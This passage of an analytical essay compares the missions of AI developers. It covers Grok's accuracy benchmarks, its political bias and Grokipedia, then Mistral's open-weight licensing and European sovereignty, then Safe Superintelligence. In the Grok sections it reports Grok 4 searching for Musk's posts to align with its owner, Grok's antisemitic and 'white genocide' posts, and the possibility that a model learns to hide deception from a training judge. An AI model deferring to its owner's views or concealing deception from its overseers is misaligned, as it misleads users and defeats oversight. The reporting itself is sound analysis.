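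xAI has since tried to train the problem away. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how a second AI model looks for deception, flattery and overconfidence during training and lowers Grok's reward when it finds them. This is a sensible method, though it can only be as good as the judge. A model might also learn to hide its lies from the judge instead of giving them up.

### Accuracy, and knowing when to stop

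The best independent evidence on accuracy comes from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests encourage AI models to guess, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank. Their test has 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining to answer. The final score runs from −100 to 100.

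The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model failed to get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Grok 4.20 had set a record on this measure by avoiding hallucination 78% of the time, although it trailed the best models from other companies in overall ability. A later version cut its hallucination rate to 17%, the lowest of any model Artificial Analysis listed at the time.

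The record did not last. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate more than doubled. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of answers per 100 questions. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as of September.

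| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | About 73% |

Grok 4.5 attempted more questions than Grok 4.3, giving 17 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. When either model gave an answer, it was right about two-thirds of the time, so Grok did not become less reliable in that sense. Answering more often is an improvement for someone doing a crossword, but perhaps not for a nurse checking a dose, who would be better off if the model told her to look it up.

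Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4.5 but was clearly the better model, with many more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. A low rate also doesn't always mean a model is good. The lowest on the September page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost everything.

Grok 4.5's overall score was good but not the best. It scored 26 in July, and the leaders had reached 43 and 44 by September, although some of that gap reflects two months of progress. Artificial Analysis says larger models commonly know more but are also more confident, and Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor. But developers can apparently avoid this trade-off. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test from October, Google's powerful Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 4%.

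xAI released Grok 4.6 in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for general ability and praised its work as an agent, but did not discuss its hallucinations. It is also becoming harder to know which model is answering. In October, Musk said that Grok Bot, xAI's agent app, would use whichever model was best for each task, and an employee said that all its bots were running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to 송 (2026), in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*. That may well give users better answers, but they would not be evidence about how xAI trains Grok.

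### The owner's opinions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, such as baseball. Like Grok's other most embarrassing failures, this had little to do with quiz questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The company promised tighter controls and began publishing its prompts.

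In July, days before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes on X (The Journal, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). xAI apologised and blamed an update that had, for about 16 hours, made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

Then users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial subjects. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one case in which Grok's written reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view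 is considered".

In *Grok* (2025), the independent software developer Simon Willison investigated why. He paid for a subscription and asked Grok to say in one word which side of the conflict it supported. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Willison then read Grok's instructions and found none to consult Musk's posts. They did include an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

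His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments, which supported his guess. The behaviour also varied between attempts. Another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

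xAI confirmed Willison's explanation on 15 July. It said Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". The company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok that its answers must come from its own "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported the change.

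xAI deserves some credit here. It admitted the problem within days, its explanation matched what an outsider had already worked out, and anyone could read the new instruction. Publishing the prompts made this kind of checking possible. The behaviour was probably an accident, too, since a company that wanted to hide Musk's influence would hardly let users watch Grok search for his posts.

But published prompts show only one of the ways an owner can influence a model. Developers also choose the text it learns from and the answers they reward. A model that had learned Musk's opinions during training would not need to look them up, and its written reasoning might never mention him. Willison also noticed that Grok 4's prompt instructed it "not [to] shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Only days earlier, xAI had removed that line from Grok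 3's prompt, apparently because of the Hitler posts.

Other companies' models may favour their makers too, and a fair comparison would put the same questions to all of them. *epistemic-bench*, a set of tests for AI models, includes one way to do this, which is to attribute the same position to different companies and check whether a model judges it more favourably when its own maker holds it. This would detect favouritism learned in training, so it would test Grok's independence better than watching what it searches for.

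### Is Grok politically even-handed?

Despite this history, Grok did well in the largest comparison of political bias, which its rival Anthropic ran. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests about politics. One request might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy, and the other for one supporting the Republicans'. An AI judge then checked whether the model had put equal effort and evidence into both.

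Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% and 94% for Anthropic's two Claude models, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic says the differences among the top four models are too small to matter. Grok also refused almost no requests. It acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers, about average among the models that did this most often but below Claude Opus 4.1's 46%.

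The main judge was one of Anthropic's own models, which would be a serious problem if Claude had won easily but makes Grok's good result more convincing. The verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5 on even-handedness also matched the judge's 92% of the time. But the researchers tested Grok and Claude with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without, which may have affected the ranking. They also looked mostly at American politics and single replies, so the test might miss a bias that builds up over a long conversation.

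Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared Grok 4 with three rivals and reached a similar conclusion. All four were left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. Grok was also the most contrarian and the most likely to take extreme positions. A model that leans hard left on some questions and hard right on others can look balanced on average, but most people would not call it fair.

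Grok's politics have been less stable than its competitors'. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of political quizzes given to seven chatbots. The chatbots had not changed much as politics shifted in Washington, with Grok the one noticeable exception. This doesn't prove that Grok's new answers were worse, since xAI may have corrected an earlier bias. But a truth-seeker's answers about abortion or taxes shouldn't depend on who won the last election.

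Musk sometimes treats a blunt answer as a sign of truthfulness. He praised Grok 4.20 as "the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land", according to Attack of the Fanboy, a video-game news site. Grok had answered "No". ChatGPT and Claude ended up answering "yes", and Gemini described the issue as complex.

The United States bought some of its land, took some by force and broke many treaties with Native American nations. A truth-seeking AI should report all of that, even to people who would rather not hear it. But whether the land is "stolen" today also depends on how long a wrong lasts and what people owe for the acts of earlier generations, so someone who knew every fact could still answer either way. Gemini's answer was probably the most accurate of the four, but Musk would count it as equivocation.

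xAI has tested for this kind of problem itself. The section on behaviour in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a test of "Epistemic Bias", along with tests of honesty and flattery. The same section in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published only a month or so later, covers honesty and flattery but not epistemic bias. That is a strange test to leave out of the section for a company that advertises truth-seeking.

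### Grokipedia

xAI's most ambitious attempt to put truth-seeking into practice is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and when Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 he promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". His complaint had some basis. Earlier research had found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left.

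For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded almost all of Grokipedia's roughly 885,000 articles within days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. Much of the text was Wikipedia's own. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and some others copied Wikipedia without one. An entry on an Indian power station reproduced the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from Wikipedia than the rest did.

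Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, and academic websites were much more prominent among them. But 7.7% of its citations were to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that those editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

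A comparison that uses a list made by Wikipedia's editors won't persuade someone who thinks those editors are biased, so Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability ratings from outside Wikipedia. Wikipedia again did better, with 27.4% of its citations going to highly rated websites, against 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a company connected to Wikipedia, though he did this research independently. Very bad sources made up only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, and an article about conspiracy theories may have good reason to cite Infowars.

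xAI has since revised the encyclopedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, collected articles from the newer version in March 2026. In their sample, the average length had fallen from about 15,500 words to 6,500, so some of the older findings may no longer hold.

Researchers asked four AI models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) to rate the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government. The scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The models found bias in 39% of the Grokipedia ratings and 29.7% of the Wikipedia ratings. In both encyclopedias, the bias was more often flattering than hostile.

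All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The gap was largest for Claude, which rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles and 35% of Wikipedia's as neutral. Grok's figures were 66% and 70%. This is rather good evidence for Grok's independence as a judge, since it gave the lower rating to an encyclopedia that it had written and its owner had promoted.

Grokipedia also described politicians on the economic right more favourably and supporters of gay rights less favourably, while Wikipedia described supporters of gay rights slightly more favourably and showed no clear preference on economics. The largest effect was fairly small. A typical difference in economic views went with a gap of about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

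The judges might share a bias, because most large AI models lean somewhat to the left. Nobody has yet checked these ratings against human readers' opinions. The judges' definition of neutrality also came from Wikipedia's own policy. When the researchers removed it and repeated 100 of the comparisons, 86% of the ratings did not change, so the definition seems to have made little difference.

Grokipedia has therefore not delivered the neutral alternative that Musk promised, at least for politicians. These studies provide much less evidence about its articles on chemistry or black holes, which matter more to a mission of understanding the universe. AI can also improve an encyclopedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had turned one Canadian actress's career section from a single very long sentence on Wikipedia into a readable summary with a table of her roles.

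### Can the truth tell an AI whom to serve?

Suppose xAI fixed all of this, and a future Grok was accurate, calibrated, honest, even-handed and independent. A government asks it whether to build a dam. Grok works out that the dam would supply electricity to two million people and flood the homes of 4,000. It correctly predicts the effects on prices, farming, health and fish.

Whether the government may force 4,000 people to move so that two million can have cheaper electricity depends on moral questions that these facts don't settle: how much each person's interests count, what the 4,000 are entitled to refuse, and whether the fish matter for their own sake. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from claims about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do without explaining the step. A truth-seeking AI would need to explain that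 step too.

Musk is still right that people would quarrel less if they agreed about more of the facts. Two people who argue about the minimum wage may both want poor workers to be better off, and disagree only about whether raising it would put those workers out of a job. An AI that found the answer could end that argument, and many political disputes are partly like this. But two people could accept all of Grok's predictions about the dam and still disagree about it, particularly if one of them lived in the valley.

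Musk could reply that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence looking for the truth would find them along with scientific ones. Some philosophers think that moral truths exist, but it is unclear how anyone would check that an AI had found them. Reality may be a good test of rocket designs, as Musk argues, but a dam produces electricity equally well whether or not it was just to build it. An AI that discovered what was right would also have to care about it, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not make it care.

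The mission also doesn't specify which truths to look for first. The same computing power could go towards a malaria vaccine, a cure for baldness or the nature of dark matter. All three are searches for truth, but they help different people. A physicist might choose dark matter over the vaccine that a mother in Malawi would almost certainly want first.

The best reply is that knowledge benefits everyone once people share it. Using a vaccine recipe for one patient leaves it available for the next. Evans and his colleagues add that people who could trust what AI systems told them would find it easier to make deals, catch fraud and run a democracy. This reply is convincing for most knowledge, and it is the strongest case that xAI's mission serves humanity as a whole. But it assumes that the knowledge gets shared. A trading firm that learns something about a company first can make money because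 others don't know it.

Some knowledge is dangerous to share with everyone. Accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious would help a few honest researchers, but also anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. xAI evidently accepts this, because it tests whether Grok refuses requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those refusals are surely right, but they come from a judgment about harm rather than from truth-seeking.

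Private facts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A man might ask Grok where his former wife lives after she has moved to get away from him. A capable AI might find her street by comparing the view in one of her photographs with public maps, and a true answer could get her killed.

Grok could protect her without lying. The standard Evans and his colleagues propose covers only what an AI states and almost always lets it stay silent, so a truthful AI can keep dangerous and private facts secret. But the standard doesn't specify which facts those are. A journalist might ask for the address of a minister's secret villa because she suspects he bought it with bribes, and the minister would call the address private too.

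Refusing to answer can also reveal the answer. Suppose an employer asks Grok whether a woman on his staff is pregnant, and Grok has the information. If it answers "no" when she isn't but refuses to answer when she is, he will soon learn that a refusal means yes. Grok could protect her only by refusing every time, even when the true answer is a harmless "no". xAI would have to decide in advance that the employee's privacy matters more than the employer's curiosity.

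## Mistral and the promise of AI in everyone's hands

xAI decides which questions Grok will answer, and its users have little say in the matter. Mistral, the French developer, offers people more control by publishing the weights of many of its models. Its mission is to make frontier AI "open to all", and its slogan promises to put that AI "in everyone's hands".

On the same page, Mistral seeks paying clients in finance, manufacturing, energy and defence. Besides HSBC and the French defence ministry, it works with the oil company TotalEnergies, the insurer AXA and ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips.

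The company has had both ambitions from the start. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, who came from Meta. Burton and Maini (2025) write in *Mistral AI* that the three were frustrated to see the industry closing its models. They quote a December 2023 interview in which Mensch said the aim was to create "a European champion with a global vocation", based on an open and decentralised approach to technology. In an interview the next year, he said that without such a champion "the road map gets set by the US", according to DT Next's *Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US*.

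Building a European champion and bringing AI to everyone are compatible but different aims. Airbus, for example, is a European champion that sells aircraft worldwide, but its mission is not to put aircraft in everyone's hands. The World Economic Forum's profile *Mistral AI* describes the company more modestly, as existing "to serve the open community and its enterprise customers". That may be the most accurate description, since it names both groups.

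### Using it, changing it and controlling it

Mistral's slogan about putting AI in everyone's hands could mean that anyone may use its AI, that anyone may download and change it, or that each organisation or country controls its own.

Letting everyone use an AI requires only a website and a low price. Burton and Maini noted that Mistral's chatbot had a free version in 2025. Developers pay $0.70 per million tokens they send to Mistral Large 4, the company's flagship model, and $2.10 per million it produces, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. The input price is less than a fifth of what Meta charges for Muse Wonder, a newer kind of rival with far more money behind it. Such access reaches the most people, but it gives them no more control than ChatGPT does, because Mistral can withdraw the models it hosts and has already retired dozens.

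Letting everyone change an AI requires published weights, a licence that permits changes, and a computer big enough to run the model. How big the computer must be depends heavily on the model. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers a rented machine for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, at $0.80 an hour. Mistral Small 4 costs $10 an hour, or $7,200 for a month of continuous use. Large 4 is bigger still. Its standard form needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*), so it belongs in a data centre. A schoolteacher who wanted to adapt a model for her pupils could manage Mistral 7B, but the weights of Large 4 would be no use to her.

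Controlling an AI takes all of that, plus engineers, a secure building and a steady supply of chips. Mistral earns much of its income by helping customers get this control. Most of them run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Even if the model weights are free, a country can't have this control if American export controls or richer buyers who ordered first keep it from buying enough advanced chips.

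An organisation can also control an AI without giving control to the people in it. If a tax office runs its own copy of Large 4, the office directs the AI, and the taxpayers whose returns it reads do not. They may get quicker refunds or face unfair audits, and the model's openness doesn't determine which.

### How open the models are

For most of its history, Mistral gave away its small models and restricted its large ones. In 2025 most of the small models carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Mistral Large was under a research licence, according to Mistral AI's *Model weights*. A student could experiment with Mistral Large, but a company had to pay to use it in its business. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch described commercial models that "deploy and ship as if they were open source". Customers could run those models themselves, a valuable option that others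 did not have.

Mistral came closest to its slogan in December 2025, when it released a family of models under Apache 2.0, including Large 3, its most capable model at the time. Mistral wrote in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) that this "puts AI in people's hands". Even then, outsiders could change Large 3 but couldn't see what it was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about its training data.

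Large 4 is open on narrower terms. Mistral offered a preview in early October 2026, trained the model for three more weeks and published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Two days later it deprecated Large 3 and started directing new users to Large 4 (Mistral AI, 2025, *Mistral Large 3*). People who had already downloaded Large 3 could keep it on the old terms.

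The new licence lets people use, change and share Large 4, including commercially, with one large exception. Cornelißen explains that any company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. A law firm can run Large 4 for its own staff, and a software company can build it into an accounting program, but a cloud company needs the separate licence before it can rent the model to customers. The rule is unclear for products that let customers type whatever they like, because the licence doesn't specify how much freedom customers can have before the product counts as hosting.

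The table sets this licence beside several that Mistral AI listed for its models in early October.

| Model | Licence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Almost any use |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Almost any use |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own | Most uses, but companies that sell model hosting need a separate licence |
| Voxtral TTS, which turns text into speech | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Non-commercial use |
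| OCR 4.1, which reads documents | "Premier", Mistral's commercial category | Use by paying customers |

Mistral had an understandable reason to add the exception. Training a model is expensive, and without the exception a big cloud company could download Large 4 and undercut Mistral's own service. But the exception also applies to small hosts, because Mistral sets no revenue threshold. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, requires a separate agreement for its Kimi K3 model only from companies whose group revenue reaches $20 million.

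Mistral is still more open than Meta, which has kept its strongest models closed since April. The harder part of its mission is making "frontier" models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 at its release, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 59. Two open Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 32 each, and DeepSeek's model also completed the index's tasks for less than a third of the cost.

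Mistral has a better case in programming. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and cites a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept an AI's changes. DeepSeek's model scored 19.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Large 4 narrowly led the open models but was far behind the closed ones, so the AI that Mistral currently opens to everyone is good but not the best.

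Open release also limits what Mistral can fix afterwards. During the preview, the company noticed that Large 4 might make it easier to attack other people's computer systems. The published version refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in Mistral's tests. Mistral plans to strengthen the safeguards further, but people who run their own copies will get the improvements only if they download them.

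### What it takes to be sovereign

Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. Few buyers achieve this completely. Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants an AI to summarise its patients' records.

The hospital first needs to know where its records would be processed. Since August 2026, Mistral has let customers choose between Europe and the United States. A hospital that chooses Europe can keep nearly all the processing there, but Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors that may be elsewhere. The hospital's lawyers would want to know who those subcontractors are and what they receive.

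Data stored in France may still be subject to foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it stores abroad. If the hospital rents space in an American firm's Paris data centre, an American court may still be able to order the firm to hand over the hospital's records. Using a European supplier reduces that risk. French authorities can still seek the records through a French judge, however, and a patient may worry more about them than about the American authorities.

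A cloud company that owns the chips can raise its prices or give the capacity to a bigger customer, and a government can order it to stop serving someone. Mistral has been building its own data centres partly for this reason. It expected to have 50 megawatts of computing capacity by the summer of 2026, according to Gerut (2026) in *‘Getting control where we can’*, and plans for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, twenty times as much. To pay for this, Mistral is asking large companies to commit to buying capacity over several years, in what it calls European Compute Units. These commitments will help determine how much it builds and whom it serves.

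Finally, the hospital needs its own copy of the model's weights. If it uses Mistral's hosted service, Mistral can replace the model with a newer one that summarises the records differently. Running Large 4 on its own machines would prevent that and avoid the question about subcontractors. But the hospital would have to buy the machines and hire people to maintain them, which could easily cost more than the summaries are worth.

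An army can justify the extra cost more easily, because losing access to a model during a war would be much worse than overpaying for it. France's armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year agreement in December 2025 (Army Recognition, *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*). The agreement covers Mistral's models, software and services, and extends to bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). Luxembourg's government has also signed a partnership with Mistral for public services and research, along with a separate contract for its armed forces (Mistral AI, *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations*, 2026).

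The promise of AI for everyone fits defence work least well, because military AI is meant to benefit a particular country. AI that helps an army plan faster protects that country's citizens, and perhaps its allies, at the expense of whoever the army is fighting. It can still be a good thing to build, particularly for a democracy with aggressive neighbours.

### A playbook for Europe

In April 2026 Mistral AI published a playbook with 22 proposals for European governments. In the introduction, Mensch warns that reliance on foreign technology exposes Europe to surveillance, economic decline and the loss of democratic freedoms. The company wants AI to be developed "for Europe and on Europe's terms", which is a different promise from making it open to all.

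Mistral's proposal involving the most money is for European public bodies, which spend about €2 trillion a year, to prefer European suppliers in strategic sectors such as AI, energy, health and defence. A qualifying company would need its seat in the EU, substantial operations there, and European owners with decisive control over its strategy. A public body could still buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent, or if its systems had to work together. EU institutions would also use European AI by default and spend at least €20 million a year on it.

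Several other proposals would create demand for the kind of infrastructure Mistral is building. Businesses would get a 20% tax credit for using certified European computing, and small firms would get 30%. Developers training very large models within the EU would have to use certified European data centres, especially for public-sector and other critical work.

Mistral also wants to settle the dispute over copyright. Every company selling AI models in Europe, whether European or foreign, would pay a revenue-based levy into a fund for European culture. In return, AI developers would no longer be liable for training on material that anyone can access on the web. A novelist who found her online short stories in a training set could no longer sue, and she might not receive any money from the fund.

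Mistral would profit from much of this, which is a reason to read the playbook carefully but not to dismiss it. According to the playbook, Europe imports more than 80% of its digital technology, and governments have good reason to worry about that, whoever points it out. Some of the proposals, such as a visa for AI researchers processed in 15 working days and computing time for students, would help Mistral's competitors just as much. The most open proposal is a public archive of out-of-copyright books, speeches, art and scientific data for training AI, which might be as useful to a developer in Jakarta as to one in Paris.

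### The dependence that remains

Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, on 3,800 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Mistral's technology chief, Lacroix, told a conference in June that there was "no equivalent in Europe" to these chips. "Today it's really about getting control where we can," he said.

Mistral does depend on American chips, but that dependence would cause trouble more slowly than dependence on a cloud service. If the United States banned sales of AI chips to France tomorrow, the ones in Mistral's data centres would keep working, and the hospital in Lyon would still get its summaries. But Mistral would struggle to train a competitive successor to Large 4, and within a few years its customers would have an independent but outdated model.

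Mistral also sells its models through the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, companies it urges Europe to rely on less. Raconteur's *Mistral bets big on European sovereign AI* argues that this is not hypocrisy, because a young company has to reach customers where they already are. That seems fair, as long as buyers realise that the French model they rent may run on an American company's computers.

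Investors bring another kind of dependence. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung. One of the co-leads was a fund backed by the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Luxembourg also invested, so it is now both a customer and a shareholder. The other investors named in Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. Foreign money alone doesn't make Mistral foreign by the standard in its own playbook, which depends on who can decide the company's strategy. The funding announcement doesn't give the investors' voting rights, so it doesn't show whether they have that power.

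Perhaps the oddest dependence is on China. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* lists models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek alongside Mistral's own. Because the weights are open, a European customer can run the Chinese models on Mistral's computers without sending any data to China, and neither developer can switch off a copy already there. But the next version will be available only if a Chinese company decides to publish it and the Chinese government allows it, and a customer can't easily tell what the model learned in training.

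### Cohere and Reflection AI

Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* calls Cohere, a Canadian developer, the company most comparable to Mistral. Like Mistral, Cohere sells sovereign AI to governments and businesses and installs it on their own computers. It focuses more on office software, with a product called North, while Mistral is moving into data centres. Cohere promises control to institutions and makes less of a claim to serve the whole public, which is less inspiring than Mistral's promise of AI in "everyone's hands" but makes it clearer who the customer is.

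Reflection AI, an American start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is closer to Mistral on openness. When it raised $2 billion in October 2025, it said it would build open-weight models in the United States as an alternative to DeepSeek's. Mensch feared that America would set Europe's road map, and Reflection makes a similar argument about China, which it fears will set the road map for everyone. If both companies succeed, people in other countries will have more models to choose from too.

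### All countries, or those that can pay?

The best argument that Mistral serves all countries is that most of them will never train a frontier model. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, could hardly build a rival to OpenAI, but it can run somebody else's model under its own rules. A much poorer country can do the same on a smaller scale. Its health ministry could rent a machine to run Mistral's Small 4 for $10 an hour and adapt the model to local languages and diseases without owing Mistral anything. Banks and armies that buy Mistral's services help pay for the models the ministry gets free.

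Countries may also want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. Lacroix said Mistral's goal is "to be a global company" and that customers see a European firm as more neutral. Customers who never buy from Mistral may still benefit from it, because a supplier with competitors has to be more careful about raising prices or cutting people off.

The counterargument is that each step towards real control costs more than the last. Anyone can chat with a Mistral model, but fewer people can run one, and only a rich organisation can own the data centre. Mistral and its investors are spending most heavily on expanding data centres. A rural clinic can't commit to buying computing capacity years ahead, as a shipping company can.

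Mistral's European policies could also disadvantage countries without a leading AI company of their own. Under the playbook's purchasing rules, a Kenyan company with a good AI system for hospitals would usually lose a European public contract to a suitable European rival, while Mistral could still sell in Kenya. Kenya could adopt the same rules, but its market is much smaller and has fewer companies to protect.

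On balance, the open weights do more for people outside Europe than anything else Mistral offers, and they are most useful when someone nearby can run them cheaply for people who can't afford the hardware. The Large 4 licence restricts this kind of business. A company in Nairobi, however small, would need Mistral's permission to host the model and sell access to local schools.

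## Missions of Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft AI and Thinking Machines

Mistral's mission is mostly about who can get AI, while the missions of the three developers in this section mostly describe the AI itself. Safe Superintelligence wants it to be safe, Microsoft AI wants it to have limits, and Thinking Machines Lab wants people to be able to retrain it. A hard case helps show whom they expect to benefit. Suppose an AI system could run a country's national health service better than its officials do, with shorter waits and fewer deaths. How much of the job should the officials give it?

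### One product and nothing before it

Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it plans to build a safe superintelligence without selling weaker systems first. On its website, it treats safety and capability as engineering problems to solve together. It wants to make its systems more capable as quickly as it can, provided that safety "always remains ahead".

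The argument for this plan is that having customers pressures a company to cut corners. If a rival is about to launch a better chatbot, the company has to choose between finishing its safety tests and keeping its users. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the "rat race" of the market exposes companies to difficult trade-offs, and that it would be nice to avoid it until his company was ready. Having no product also saves money. His company had raised $3 billion by then, and he said its research budget was closer to other companies' than it looked, because they spend much of their money running models for customers. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

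But when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He gave two reasons to change it. Superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and people might need to see powerful AI in use before they could understand it. An essay about future AI may be interesting, he said, but seeing an AI do what the essay describes is "incomparable". He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, which he said might affect the company's plans.

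Patel also raised what is probably the best objection to the straight shot. Engineers made aircraft and Linux safer mostly by letting people use them and fixing the failures that emerged. He couldn't think of a technology that had become safe mainly because its designers thought hard about safety beforehand.

Sutskever replied that he would release even a straight-shot superintelligence gradually. He pictures a mind that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all, and compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who becomes a programmer or a doctor, learning partly by trial and error. This answers much of the objection. But a system that learns medicine by trial and error may make some of its errors on patients, and the public would be exposed to a far more capable learner than the chatbots with which other companies made their early mistakes.

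In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence and would supply chips to increase the startup's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said his team had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people, and that one investor expected its first language model within days. There was no clear sign of a launch by early December.

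Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. If so, the company is less insulated from commercial pressure than its website suggests. But Sutskever had already turned down Meta's offer to buy the company while raising money at a $32 billion valuation. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta, but Sutskever said nobody else did.

### Care for anything that can feel

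The company's website doesn't say who should benefit from its one product, but in the interview Sutskever suggested that companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can feel, for example suffering or enjoyment. This group is wider than humanity because it includes many other animals, and it would include AI systems if they turned out to have feelings.

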